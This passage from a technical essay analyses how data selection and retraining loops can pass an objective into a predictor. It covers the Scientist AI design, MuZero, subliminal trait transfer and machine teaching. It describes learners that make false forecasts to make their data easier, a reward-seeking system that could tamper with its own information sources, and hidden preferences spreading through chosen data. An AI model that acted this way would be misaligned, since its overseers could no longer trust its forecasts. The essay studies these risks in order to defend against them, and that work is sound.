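| Value fit, limited class | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

The model in the second row is wrong about states 2 and 3, but it still gives every policy the right value because these states always have the same value. If the goal changed so that entering state 3 carried a heavy penalty, a planner using the model would wrongly choose b, which actually leads to state 3 in 40 percent of cases, while a never does. Adding a function that gives states 2 and 3 different values would rule the model out. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only a perfect model is left.

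In the last two rows, the model class cannot represent the true probabilities because it forces states 1 and 3 to be equally likely. Likelihood training gets the probability of state 2 right and splits the rest evenly between states 1 and 3, which makes action a look worse than action b. The value fit matches the true probability of state 1 as closely as the model class allows. For action a, it gives probability zero to state 2, which occurs 40 percent of the time. Its log loss is therefore infinite, but it leads to the right plan.

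A selector can't correct the likelihood fit by running action *a* more often. Each action has its own parameter, so the best fit for *a* is the same whether *a* makes up 1 percent of the record or 99 percent.

Grimm and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task, using data from random actions. The value-based models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. Both kinds of model learned from data collected the same way, so the advantage came from the loss.

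### Two ways of weighting errors

The likelihood loss on selected data, as given by the weighted-KL result, and a value-based loss look like this:

```
likelihood:   Σ_x q_U(x) · KL( P(y|x) || p_θ(y|x) )

value:        Σ_x q(x) · [ Σ_y ( P(y|x) − p_θ(y|x) ) · V_U(y) ]²
```

V_U(y) is the value of outcome y under the objective U. In the likelihood loss, U affects only q, which multiplies every error about experiment x by the same factor. In the value loss, U also affects the relative weights of different errors about x. When errors are small, the KL divergence is close to ½ Σ_y (P − p_θ)²/P, so an error of a given size counts more if the outcome is rare. The value loss weights the same error by V_U(y), and errors with opposite effects on the expected value cancel.

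A good likelihood fit is useful for every goal. If V_U lies between 0 and 1, the error in the expected value at x is at most the square root of KL/2. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the error to 0.1 for any such goal. A small error in expected value does not limit the divergence, as the infinite log loss of the value fit shows.

Sometimes the two losses agree. For a straight line fitted to y = x², with Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation σ, the divergence at x is the line's squared error divided by 2σ². If the laboratory's goal is a high reading, so that V_U(y) = y, the value error is the squared error itself. On data from [1, 2], both losses are lowest for the line 3x − 13/6, so putting the goal into the loss would not change the fitted line.

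Likelihood training and training with a value loss differ when the record contains something predictable that is unrelated to the goal. Suppose half of a laboratory's recipes always leave a green residue and the other half a blue one. Within each colour, half the recipes succeed 60 percent of the time and half 40 percent. A very small predictor can learn either the colours or the success rates, but not both. If the laboratory runs all recipes equally often, learning the colours lowers the log loss by 0.69 per run, while learning the success rates lowers it by only 0.02. Likelihood training therefore learns the colours, while training with a value loss for success learns the success rates, because colour doesn't affect that loss.

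Selection could produce the same result only if about 99.7 percent of the runs had the same colour, because the predictor could then predict the colour without learning anything about the recipes. Running the better recipes more often would have the opposite effect. If they made up 90 percent of the runs, learning the success rates would lower the log loss by only 0.007, because nearly every recipe in the record would succeed at the same rate.

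### Likelihood and reward in practice

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues found a weak correlation between likelihood and reward in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They called the gap between training a model for likelihood and using it for reward "objective mismatch". They tested 2,400 models of the robot and 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole.

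Models that assigned higher likelihood to an expert's data tended to earn more reward. This relationship did not hold when the test data covered more of the possible situations. Accuracy in situations that a good controller never reaches was therefore a poor predictor of reward, which supports the idea that where a model makes errors matters.

Weighting the right situations isn't always enough, though. The altered model that lost about half its reward was a cart model in which Lambert and colleagues had adjusted only the last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood on data from the model's own controller rose slightly. In this case the weighting q already favoured the situations that the controller visited, but the likelihood still didn't show which model was better.

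In another experiment, each training point received a weight that fell exponentially with its distance from an expert's path. This reweighting improved the reward when there were few training points, but made results more variable when there were many. Training only on points very close to the path reduced the reward, because the controller sometimes strayed from the path and the model was unreliable there. The method also requires the best path in advance, which a laboratory looking for a new recipe doesn't have.

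In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) avoid this requirement by weighting data according to the current policy. They had found that a model trained on all past data could be accurate on average but much less accurate for the newest policy, even after long training. Their method, policy-adapted model learning, gives more weight to data from old policies that are similar to the current one, and the most weight to data from the current policy itself. The loss is still ordinary likelihood, and the reward affects the data weights only through its influence on the policies.

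They added the method to MBPO, a system that trains its policy on experience simulated by a learned model. The table gives the average rewards on three simulated robots. For the weighting by age, it shows the results for the best of four settings.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past data weighted equally | 3,126 | 4,366 | 4,148 |
| Newer data weighted more, by age | 3,383 | 4,643 | 5,198 |
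| Data from similar policies weighted more | 3,641 | 5,304 | 5,885 |

The improvement ranges from 16 to 42 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model may generalise less well and that the method may be poorly suited to exploration.

Their method also learned faster than VaGraM, a value-based system, on most of the six robots they tested. In their survey of objective mismatch, Wei and colleagues report that TOM, which also reweights likelihood, beat VaGraM in all but one environment. So giving some training examples more weight can work better than changing which kinds of error the loss penalises. These tests may favour reweighting, however, because the robots' observations are mostly joint positions and speeds, which contain little irrelevant detail for a value loss to ignore.

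### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero learns from games it played using its own search, so it combines a value-based loss with selected data. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well its model could evaluate other ways of playing. They trained 30 agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a moon-landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the model's forecasts for every possible sequence of four or eight actions with the rewards those actions earned.

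The model's error in predicting an action sequence's value was larger the less likely MuZero was to choose that sequence. Even for MuZero's own policy, the forecasts were accurate only over a few steps. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner using such a model is unlikely to discover those policies by search alone.

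He and colleagues confirmed this by removing the learned action probabilities that guide the search. Planning could still find good actions when it used the real rules of each game, but with MuZero's model it failed completely in the landing game and Breakout, and worked only partly in the pole task. The action probabilities normally keep the search close to familiar play, where the model is more accurate.

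Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) offer a theoretical reason in *Proper Value Equivalence*. They show, under a smoothness assumption, that a low MuZero loss guarantees accurate values only for the policy that collected the data. To guarantee an optimal plan, the model has to give the right value to every deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random). They added a loss term that also penalizes incorrect values under stored past policies, which produced a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

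Coverage therefore matters for both kinds of training. A value loss can let a model ignore irrelevant details, but it doesn't supply data about actions that nobody tried.

### Value losses that distort probabilities

A value-based loss can also make a forecast less accurate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of losses like MuZero's to train models that draw their outcomes at random. Such a loss compares the value of a randomly drawn prediction with the value of a real outcome. Its average equals the error that training should reduce plus the variance of the model's own predictions, so training also favours models with too little randomness.

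Take the recipe that works 70 percent of the time, and give success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. If the model predicts success with probability p, its prediction differs from the real outcome with probability

```
p · 0.3  +  (1 − p) · 0.7   =   0.7 − 0.4p
```

This is also the average squared loss, and it is lowest at p = 1. Training on this loss would therefore produce a forecast of certain success, whereas likelihood training produces a forecast of 0.7. Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's loss by drawing at least two predictions and subtracting their estimated variance. MuZero avoids the problem because its dynamics function is deterministic and can forecast the average value, 0.7, directly.

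Other planning systems use optimistic models on purpose. Wei and colleagues describe a method by Chow and colleagues (2020) in which the best model multiplies the true probability of each next state by e^V, where V is the state's value, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If success has a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, the forecast for a recipe that works half the time would be e/(e + 1), or 73 percent. The policy's objective includes a correction for the difference between the model and the world. A person who read the model's forecasts without that correction would get answers biased towards the goal.

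Input selection doesn't multiply the probabilities of good outcomes in this way, but weighting records by their outcomes would have much the same effect as Chow and colleagues' method.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent argument for skipping prediction. AI agents that write machine-learning programs can be slow if they run every candidate, so some use a language model to predict which program will do better. Lee, Yang and colleagues instead trained a model to choose between two programs directly, using 5,000 pairs whose real scores they knew. It picked the better program in 79.4 percent of 12,438 test pairs, compared with 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose language models.

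That gap doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone, because the general-purpose models weren't trained on the 5,000 pairs. Before that training, their model scored 54.5 percent. A fair comparison would require training a likelihood model on the full logs of the same runs.

Lee and colleagues prove that such a likelihood model can fail in a simple case. Program 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and program 2 with probability 0.3. Each log records whether the program succeeded, along with ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, which are "yes" with probability 0.1 for program 1 and 0.9 for program 2. The model must use one rate for all eleven entries of a program, so likelihood training gives rates of 0.16 and 0.85, and the agent always picks the worse program. A single irrelevant entry would also reverse the choice, with rates of 0.45 and 0.60. Each program has its own rate, so again, more runs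 of either program wouldn't help.

Models of video have a similar difficulty with moving backgrounds. *Segment to Focus* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model trained to reconstruct whole images copied an irrelevant background video pixel by pixel. When the loss counted only errors within a mask around the agent, the agent stayed sharp and the background became a blurry texture. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, removed pixel reconstruction altogether. The new model matched the standard one on plain scenes and did substantially better on scenes with distractions, although its loss doesn't use value either.

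A selector can do little about such backgrounds, because they move regardless of what the agent does. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's predictions for different actions can become indistinguishable in these scenes while its training loss keeps improving. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average prediction over all actions, without changing the trained model. This removes what the predictions have in common and leaves the part that a planner can influence.

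Mismatch also occurs without distracting video. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) followed a model of the moon-landing game through training. The model's prediction errors kept falling, but the reward from planning with it could rise and then collapse.

### How to tell the two kinds of predictor apart

Selection makes a likelihood-trained predictor only somewhat more like a value-equivalent one. It can make the predictor more accurate about the experiments the selector prefers and less accurate about the rest, but it can't change the relative weight of outcomes within an experiment, so the predictor still has to learn the residue colours along with the yield. If the model class contains the truth and coverage is good, selection eventually has no effect, while a value loss still allows a model that is wrong about everything irrelevant to the goal.

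An experiment in the dye laboratory could test for this difference. The target would specify the absorbance at only one of the three wavelengths, and a predictor's errors would be measured at all three, on mixtures the selector often ran and on new random ones. A predictor trained by likelihood on selected data should forecast well at all three wavelengths for the mixtures the selector often ran, with larger errors at all three for the random ones. A value-based model trained on well-spread data should be accurate at the target wavelength for both kinds of mixture, but could be far off at the other two.

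A predictor with too little capacity could make this pattern harder to detect, since likelihood training might also neglect a wavelength that is hard to predict. If the laboratory controls the training, it can run a cleaner test by fixing one record and refitting the predictor under two different objectives with the same random seed. A value-based predictor could change between the two fits, but a likelihood-trained one would be identical because line 4 of the loop doesn't contain the objective U.

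## Scientist AI's training rule and data gathered between runs

Scientist AI's training rule forbids any training signal that depends on what the predictor's predictions lead to, so a predictor that follows it would be identical in both of those fits. But the test and the rule both hold the record fixed. If a laboratory retrains the predictor after every batch of experiments, each training run can follow the rule while the selector decides what goes into the next record.

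### What the rule covers

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that learns from a dataset D_n of n true statements. Each statement is either a fact that somebody has checked, such as an instrument reading, or a report that a named source made some claim. The training target is the exact Bayesian posterior for this dataset, P_n, and the dataset does not change during the run.

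Two requirements keep consequences out of training. One of them, Requirement 3.36, forbids the objective, the parameter updates and the choice of checkpoint (the saved copy of the model that the developers keep) from rewarding or ranking a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. For example, if publishing a price estimate would move the market, training may correct a wrong forecast of the movement, but it may not favour a predictor for causing it.

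Requirement 5.4 is a mathematical version, called consequence-invariant training. If possible futures are swapped with one another without changing the past or any prior probabilities, training has to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a marker on a line moves one step left or right each turn, and the deployed forecast influences the direction. The swap is a reflection of the line about zero. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −5 from the mirrored positions. It could still steer towards zero, which the reflection leaves in place, a limit acknowledged in the paper. The requirement applies to the training process because a half-trained network almost certainly lacks the symmetry, although the exact posterior has it.

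The paper also gives each observation a selection variable, which records which statement was observed. The predictor therefore conditions both on the statement being true and on its having been selected. In every causal model the paper allows, the predictions deployed after training on D_n cannot cause the observations in D_n.

This last restriction covers only a predictor's influence on its own training data. Suppose the first run trains on 1,000 results and the second on those plus 100 more. Neither predictor can have influenced the results it was trained on, but the first may well have influenced the 100 new results if a selector consulted it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow for such data. Consequences that people observe after deployment cannot enter the current dataset, but they can be added as ordinary observations to a larger one for a later run.

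By the second run, the first predictor's influence is part of the past. Requirement 5.4 only compares futures that share the same past, so it does not apply to that influence.

### An argument about the sequence of runs

The following argument is an inference from these definitions. Bengio and colleagues do not make it themselves.

1. Each run uses a fixed dataset and a training signal that doesn't contain the selection objective U.
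2. Between runs, a selector that pursues U consults the latest predictor to choose experiments.
3. The results join the dataset for the next run.
4. The next predictor therefore depends on U.

If these premises hold, every run can satisfy both requirements while the sequence of runs forms the retraining loop. To conclude that the predictor acquires a goal, one needs a further premise:

5. Its dependence on U makes the predictor favour U.

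Premise 1 restates the rule. Premise 2 depends on how people use the predictor, and it closely matches the research cycle in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues. Their system keeps a probability distribution over scientific theories. A neural network called the experiment generator proposes experiments and is more likely to propose those with high information gain about the theories. Calculating information gain takes a lot of computation, so another network learns to estimate it from simulated cases. To simulate a case, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory, then a result that would be plausible if the theory were true. Humans then run or simulate the experiments that the generator proposes.

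In this design, U is information rather than yield. The generator also samples experiments instead of always picking the top-scoring one, so it should respond less abruptly to small changes in the predictor.

The Scientist AI is a second selector in the same design, because it acts as a guardrail and screens proposed experiments to avoid dangerous or unethical ones. Its forecasts of harm therefore help determine its later training data. As with recipe B, an overly pessimistic forecast can persist, because if the guardrail wrongly predicts that a safe reaction will explode, nobody runs the reaction. This bias towards caution is probably desirable in a guardrail, although it could needlessly prevent research in useful areas of chemistry.

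Elsewhere, the 2025 paper describes training on a static dataset with no feedback loop to the outside world. The research cycle adds to the dataset, so that description can only apply to a single run.

The 2026 paper's explicit permission supports premise 3, but the paper's introduction is stricter and excludes any "on-policy feedback loop" in which the model's deployed outputs generate training gradients. Read broadly, this would rule out the retraining loop, because the first predictor's forecasts helped produce the data used to train the second. A narrower reading, which excludes only feedback within a run, fits the permission better. The paper doesn't settle whether the exclusion covers a selector that only consulted the previous predictor.

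Premise 4 is certainly true of the dataset. Whether it is true of the predictor depends largely on two of the paper's assumptions: that some hypothesis in the model class is correct, and that, as n grows, the data reveal as much about the world's causal structure as all observable facts together could. A selector that permanently abandons recipe B can break the second assumption. If both hold, U's influence on an exact posterior should fade as data accumulate. But a laboratory has a finite record and a finite network, so the influence may last as long as anyone uses the predictor.

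Premise 5 is the weakest. According to the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a classifier trained by ordinary log-likelihood has no goal, but one that artificially puts twice as much weight on one class has a preference. For the recipe that works 70 percent of the time, doubling the weight of every success would raise the forecast to 82 percent (1.4/1.7). By this criterion, outcome selection can give a predictor a preference, while input selection with a complete record does not.

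The argument therefore shows that the rule leaves a gap, but not that a goal reaches the predictor through it. The gap matters for the paper's main theorem, which bounds the probability that a training run produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit if used behind a guardrail. Repetition alone is a minor problem. If the bound is one in a million for each run, the probability that any of 100 runs goes wrong is at most one in 10,000. But the theorem calculates the harm using P_n, the posterior given the current record. If the selector has left little data on some hazard in the record, P_n is uncertain about that hazard too, but the theorem still uses it to assess every predictor. The safety argument so needs a separate assumption, that a guardrail based on P_n itself would be safe enough.

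### The designers' reply

Bengio and colleagues have a strong answer to this, because they never promised a system without goals. Someone or something has to run experiments, search databases and adapt to the results. They assign this work to people or to the scaffold, the code that calls the predictor and decides what to do with its answers. The scaffold has to choose by explicit criteria that auditors have checked. If a laboratory wants a high yield, that goal is written down where anyone can read, criticise or replace it. The predictor gives the same honest forecasts to a scaffold with a different goal.

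So their theorem is consistent with the loop as a whole pursuing U. They limit the guarantee to misalignment that arises in the predictor itself, and exclude the safety of agentic systems built on it, deliberate misuse, and harm from honest mistakes due to too little data. If a predictor has too little data about red dye because its selector wanted yellow, its errors about red dye are honest mistakes.

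The arrangement also has a practical advantage over reinforcement learning. A laboratory can replace the selector, collect new data, refit the predictor and measure what changed. In reinforcement learning, a goal can be spread through parameters that nobody can interpret.

The reply is harder to apply to the 2025 experiment generator, which is a neural network trained with a reward. An auditor can read the reward, but not the reasons for a particular choice. For learned components that choose which tools to call, the 2026 paper requires that success mean an improvement in the predictor's training objective, not an effect on the world. A generator that seeks information at least comes close to meeting this condition, while one that seeks yield does not.

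In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a system rewarded for information, which sounds harmless, might try to tamper with its sources of information when designing real experiments. They suggested defining experiments to exclude such tampering and having the system reason as if its own computations were outside the world it studies.

An audit of the goal also doesn't show how the selector's choices affected the data. "Maximise yield" is an explicit criterion, but the resulting data may still lack whole regions of chemistry. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody constructed the dataset so that deploying the posterior would cause a particular downstream effect. They think selecting data this way would be difficult and "very unlikely to happen by accident", and they leave such attacks outside their analysis.

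### What a selector can convey with true data

Whether that judgement is right depends on how much influence a selector can have without falsifying anything. Research on machine teaching studies the limits of what choosing examples can achieve. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a teacher who already knows which model the learner should end up with and looks for a small training set that will produce it.

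Their first example is a threshold between 0 and 1, with every point below it labeled negative and every point above it labeled positive. A learner that receives labels for random points needs about 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001, because 1,000 random points lie about 0.001 apart on average. An active learner needs about 10, because each step of a binary search halves the remaining interval. A teacher needs only 2, a negative point just below the threshold and a positive point just above it.

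The random learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, and the active learner needs on the order of log(1/ε). *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this comparison as its standard illustration. The teacher needs 2 labels, however small ε is. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) attributes the difference to the fact that an active learner still has to explore the boundary, while a teacher can guide the learner. The paper also notes that the theory measures the power and limits of an adversary who supplies misleading training examples.

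The advantage can be even greater in more dimensions. A support vector machine draws its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Zhu and colleagues show that two points are enough to teach it any flat boundary in any number of dimensions.

An experiment selector resembles an "honest teacher", who chooses the points but has to label them correctly, unlike a "lying teacher", who can attach any label to any point. An honest teacher can still mislead a learner through the choice of points. Suppose points range from 0 to 1, those above a true threshold of 0.3 are positive, and the learner puts its estimate of the threshold halfway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. If these are at 0.29 and 0.91, the estimate is 0.6. By choosing two true examples, a selector could put the estimate almost anywhere between 0.15 and 0.65. Thousands of further examples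 would change nothing if they were all below 0.29 or above 0.91.

An exact Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would also have an average estimate of 0.6 under the same selection. But it would not be confidently wrong like the other learner, because its posterior would be spread evenly from 0.29 to 0.91. That range includes the true threshold and would make clear how little the learner knew.

Doing this on purpose takes knowledge that most selectors don't have. The selector needs a rough idea of the truth to tell which points are safe to show. It also has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin, y = θx. A least-squares learner can learn the slope from one true point. Ridge regression, which penalises large slopes, learns too small a slope from the same point. With a true slope of 2, a point at x = 1 and a penalty weight of 1, it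 learns a slope of 1. A teacher who is allowed to lie can correct this by raising the label from 2 to 4, but an honest teacher has to choose a point further out, such as x = 10, which gives a slope of 1.98.

So it is hard to control a predictor precisely by selecting true data, which supports the view that this won't happen by accident. Distorting its predictions crudely is much easier. The chemists who kept using the same few amines weren't modeling a learner or trying to teach one, yet predictors trained on their records did worse than those trained on random experiments.

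Bengio and colleagues argue that a distortion would cause serious harm only if it produced many errors that fit together. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of otherwise comparable predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

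Selected data are a good reason to doubt that the errors are independent. If the record lacks a type of conversation, a network may learn a false rule, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, and make all 10,000 errors because of it. If 1 percent of comparable predictors learned that rule, 1 percent would make all those errors. A posterior that reflected the evidence would be uncertain about the missing conversations, and a cautious guardrail would then withhold approval. The danger comes from a network that is confident where it has no data, like the learner that put its threshold at 0.6.

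### Traits that pass through selected data

Experiments on language models have tested something close to accidental teaching. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes began to express the same obsession, an effect called subliminal learning.

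*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight more kinds of training task, but the results varied widely. Lists of names passed on all nine animal preferences tested. Summaries of news stories almost always passed on a preference for whales but never one for giraffes.

In those studies the first model wrote the data. An experiment selector only chooses, so studies of selection are more relevant. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports one that used an existing collection of preference data, meaning pairs of answers with one marked as better. A scoring method picked out the pairs most favourable to a chosen trait, either sycophancy or misalignment. Five models showed more of the trait after training on the selected pairs than after training on a random subset, and an automated audit detected the traits. But the scoring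 method targeted the trait from the start, so this is evidence about deliberate selection. The training method also compares good answers with bad ones, unlike likelihood training on a complete record.

In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to accidental transfer. They trained models called curators to prefer owls. For each of 8,000 photographs, the curators then chose one of eight nearly identical versions, which differed slightly in cropping, colour and compression. The curators selected the version that made an ordinary human-written caption most probable, and nothing in this score referred to owls. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the same base model, called students, on the chosen images and captions.

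The students acquired some of the preference. When asked to choose among eight animals, students of one model answered "owl" 39.1 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent for students of neutral curators. In three other models the increase was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, but a more sensitive measure based on answer probabilities showed a shift in all of them. In 235 of 240 comparisons, the students scored higher on that measure than students trained on randomly changed selections. Preferences for camels, oak trees and a particular US president passed to students of several models in the same way. In two models, the students passed the owl preference on to a second generation through captions that did not explicitly mention owls.

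Choosing one of eight versions can carry at most 3 bits of information, so 8,000 choices can carry up to 24,000 bits even if every caption is true. The choices were also hard to detect. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell which curators had chosen an image, and the classifiers were right about half the time for two of the models and at most 60 percent of the time for the others.

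Several features of this study don't carry over to a laboratory. The curators saw the caption before they chose the image, whereas an experiment selector has to choose before the result exists. The curators and students also started from the same base model. Scientist AI's designers don't plan to start their predictor from a pretrained language model, and if every run began from new random parameters, there would be no shared starting point. Finally, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their students mainly through LoRA, which trains a small add-on while most of the model stays fixed. If subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, as the earlier paper's title says, the effect may not appear in a network trained from scratch.

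On this evidence, "very unlikely to happen by accident" seems reasonable for a complicated harmful effect but too confident for a simple preference. A preference for owls came through even though nobody aimed for it in the selection step. But researchers had first given the curators that preference, and the study that found transfer between unrelated models used a selection method that aimed at the trait.

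### When someone selects predictors instead of data

A laboratory that keeps whichever predictor did best in use can end up with one that makes false forecasts, as with recipes M and N. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of this effect. A learner forecasts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next turn and becomes perfectly predictable. The false forecast adds 0.25 or slightly more to the average squared error and removes the other quantity's entire variance, so if that variance is 1, the false forecast lowers the learner's overall error.

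Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never took the opportunity, because each update treats the data as fixed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often made the false forecast, although the loss function had not changed. A learner that happened to exaggerate got easier data and therefore a lower loss, so population-based training copied it.

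They tried to prevent this by moving the learners among several copies of the environment, so that the benefit of an exaggerated forecast went to whichever learner came next. In the small tests, this reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made click predictions more accurate and changed users' interests more.

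Requirement 3.36 blocks this route within a training run by forbidding the choice of checkpoints by the errors they make after deployment. The same route is easier to overlook between runs. A laboratory that tries ten training set-ups over a year and keeps the most successful one has built the same kind of outer loop, except that it selects among whole runs instead of learners. The formal requirement covers only a training process, but the introduction to the 2026 paper also rules out letting deployment outcomes influence the selection of future predictors, and a laboratory that wants the benefit of the design should follow that broader rule.

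### Which safeguards close which route

The table compares four safeguards.

| Route from the objective to the predictor | Record the reasons for choices | Fixed random share | Test on random experiments | Label choices as an agent's acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices based on something missing from the log | closes it | helps if the missing factor is random too | reveals it under the same condition | no effect |
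| Experiments that the selector neglects | no effect | closes it slowly | reveals it | no effect |
| Results dropped because of their outcome | helps if the log covers the dropping | no effect | reveals it if the test keeps every result | no effect |
| A predictor too limited to fit everything | no effect | moves the errors | reveals it | no effect |
| A predictor that learns the selector's choices | no effect | weakens it slightly | no effect | helps partly |
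| Choosing predictors by their results in use | no effect | no effect | closes it if the test decides instead | no effect |

Recording the reasons for each choice would have prevented the problem with the technicians who sniffed their reagent bottles. Scientist AI's selection variables record which statement was observed but not why, so the laboratory would have to log the reason as a separate observation. But people often can't give their real reasons, and a neural experiment generator doesn't provide any. Controlling the selector's inputs is more reliable. If the selector is a program that receives only the log, nothing outside the log can influence its choices, however it works internally. The laboratory should also save the list of candidates and the probability of each choice, because corrections such as LURE need them.

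Choosing a fixed share of experiments at random provides data on those the selector neglects. If one run in 20 is a random choice between recipes A and B, B still gets about 100 trials in every 4,000 runs after the selector stops choosing it. In the threshold example, there is less than a 1 percent chance that five random points would all miss the gap between 0.29 and 0.91. But random choice covers a large space poorly. With the same share, a region that contains one in 10,000 possible experiments gets an average of one random run in every 200,000 runs. And no responsible laboratory would choose at random among experiments that might explode, so there are no random runs where forecasts of harm matter most. For those experiments, the laboratory has to rely on simulation, smaller-scale tests or caution.

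Testing on experiments that no selector chose doesn't change the predictor, but it is the only one of the four that can reveal a problem nobody has thought of. A set of 300 random experiments has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from any given region that covers 1 percent of the possibilities. One result can reveal only a large error, so important regions need more experiments. The test results have to stay out of the training data, and the bottles, instruments and operators also have to be chosen at random, or the test will repeat the hidden selection in the record.

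Labelling is part of the Scientist AI design. Instead of only listing mixtures, the record would state that an optimiser with a yellow target chose mixture 31. The predictor can then treat the choice as evidence about the optimiser rather than a pattern to continue. This guards against imitation, but the predictor still learns what the optimiser would do next. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues acknowledges that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carrying out the answers. A predictor trained on years of labelled choices would answer such questions very well. A laboratory that only needs forecasts of readings can avoid this by giving the predictor each choice as an input and never training it to predict one. Scientist AI can't do this because it is supposed to answer questions about anything, including agents,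 so the guardrail would have to recognise such questions and refuse them.
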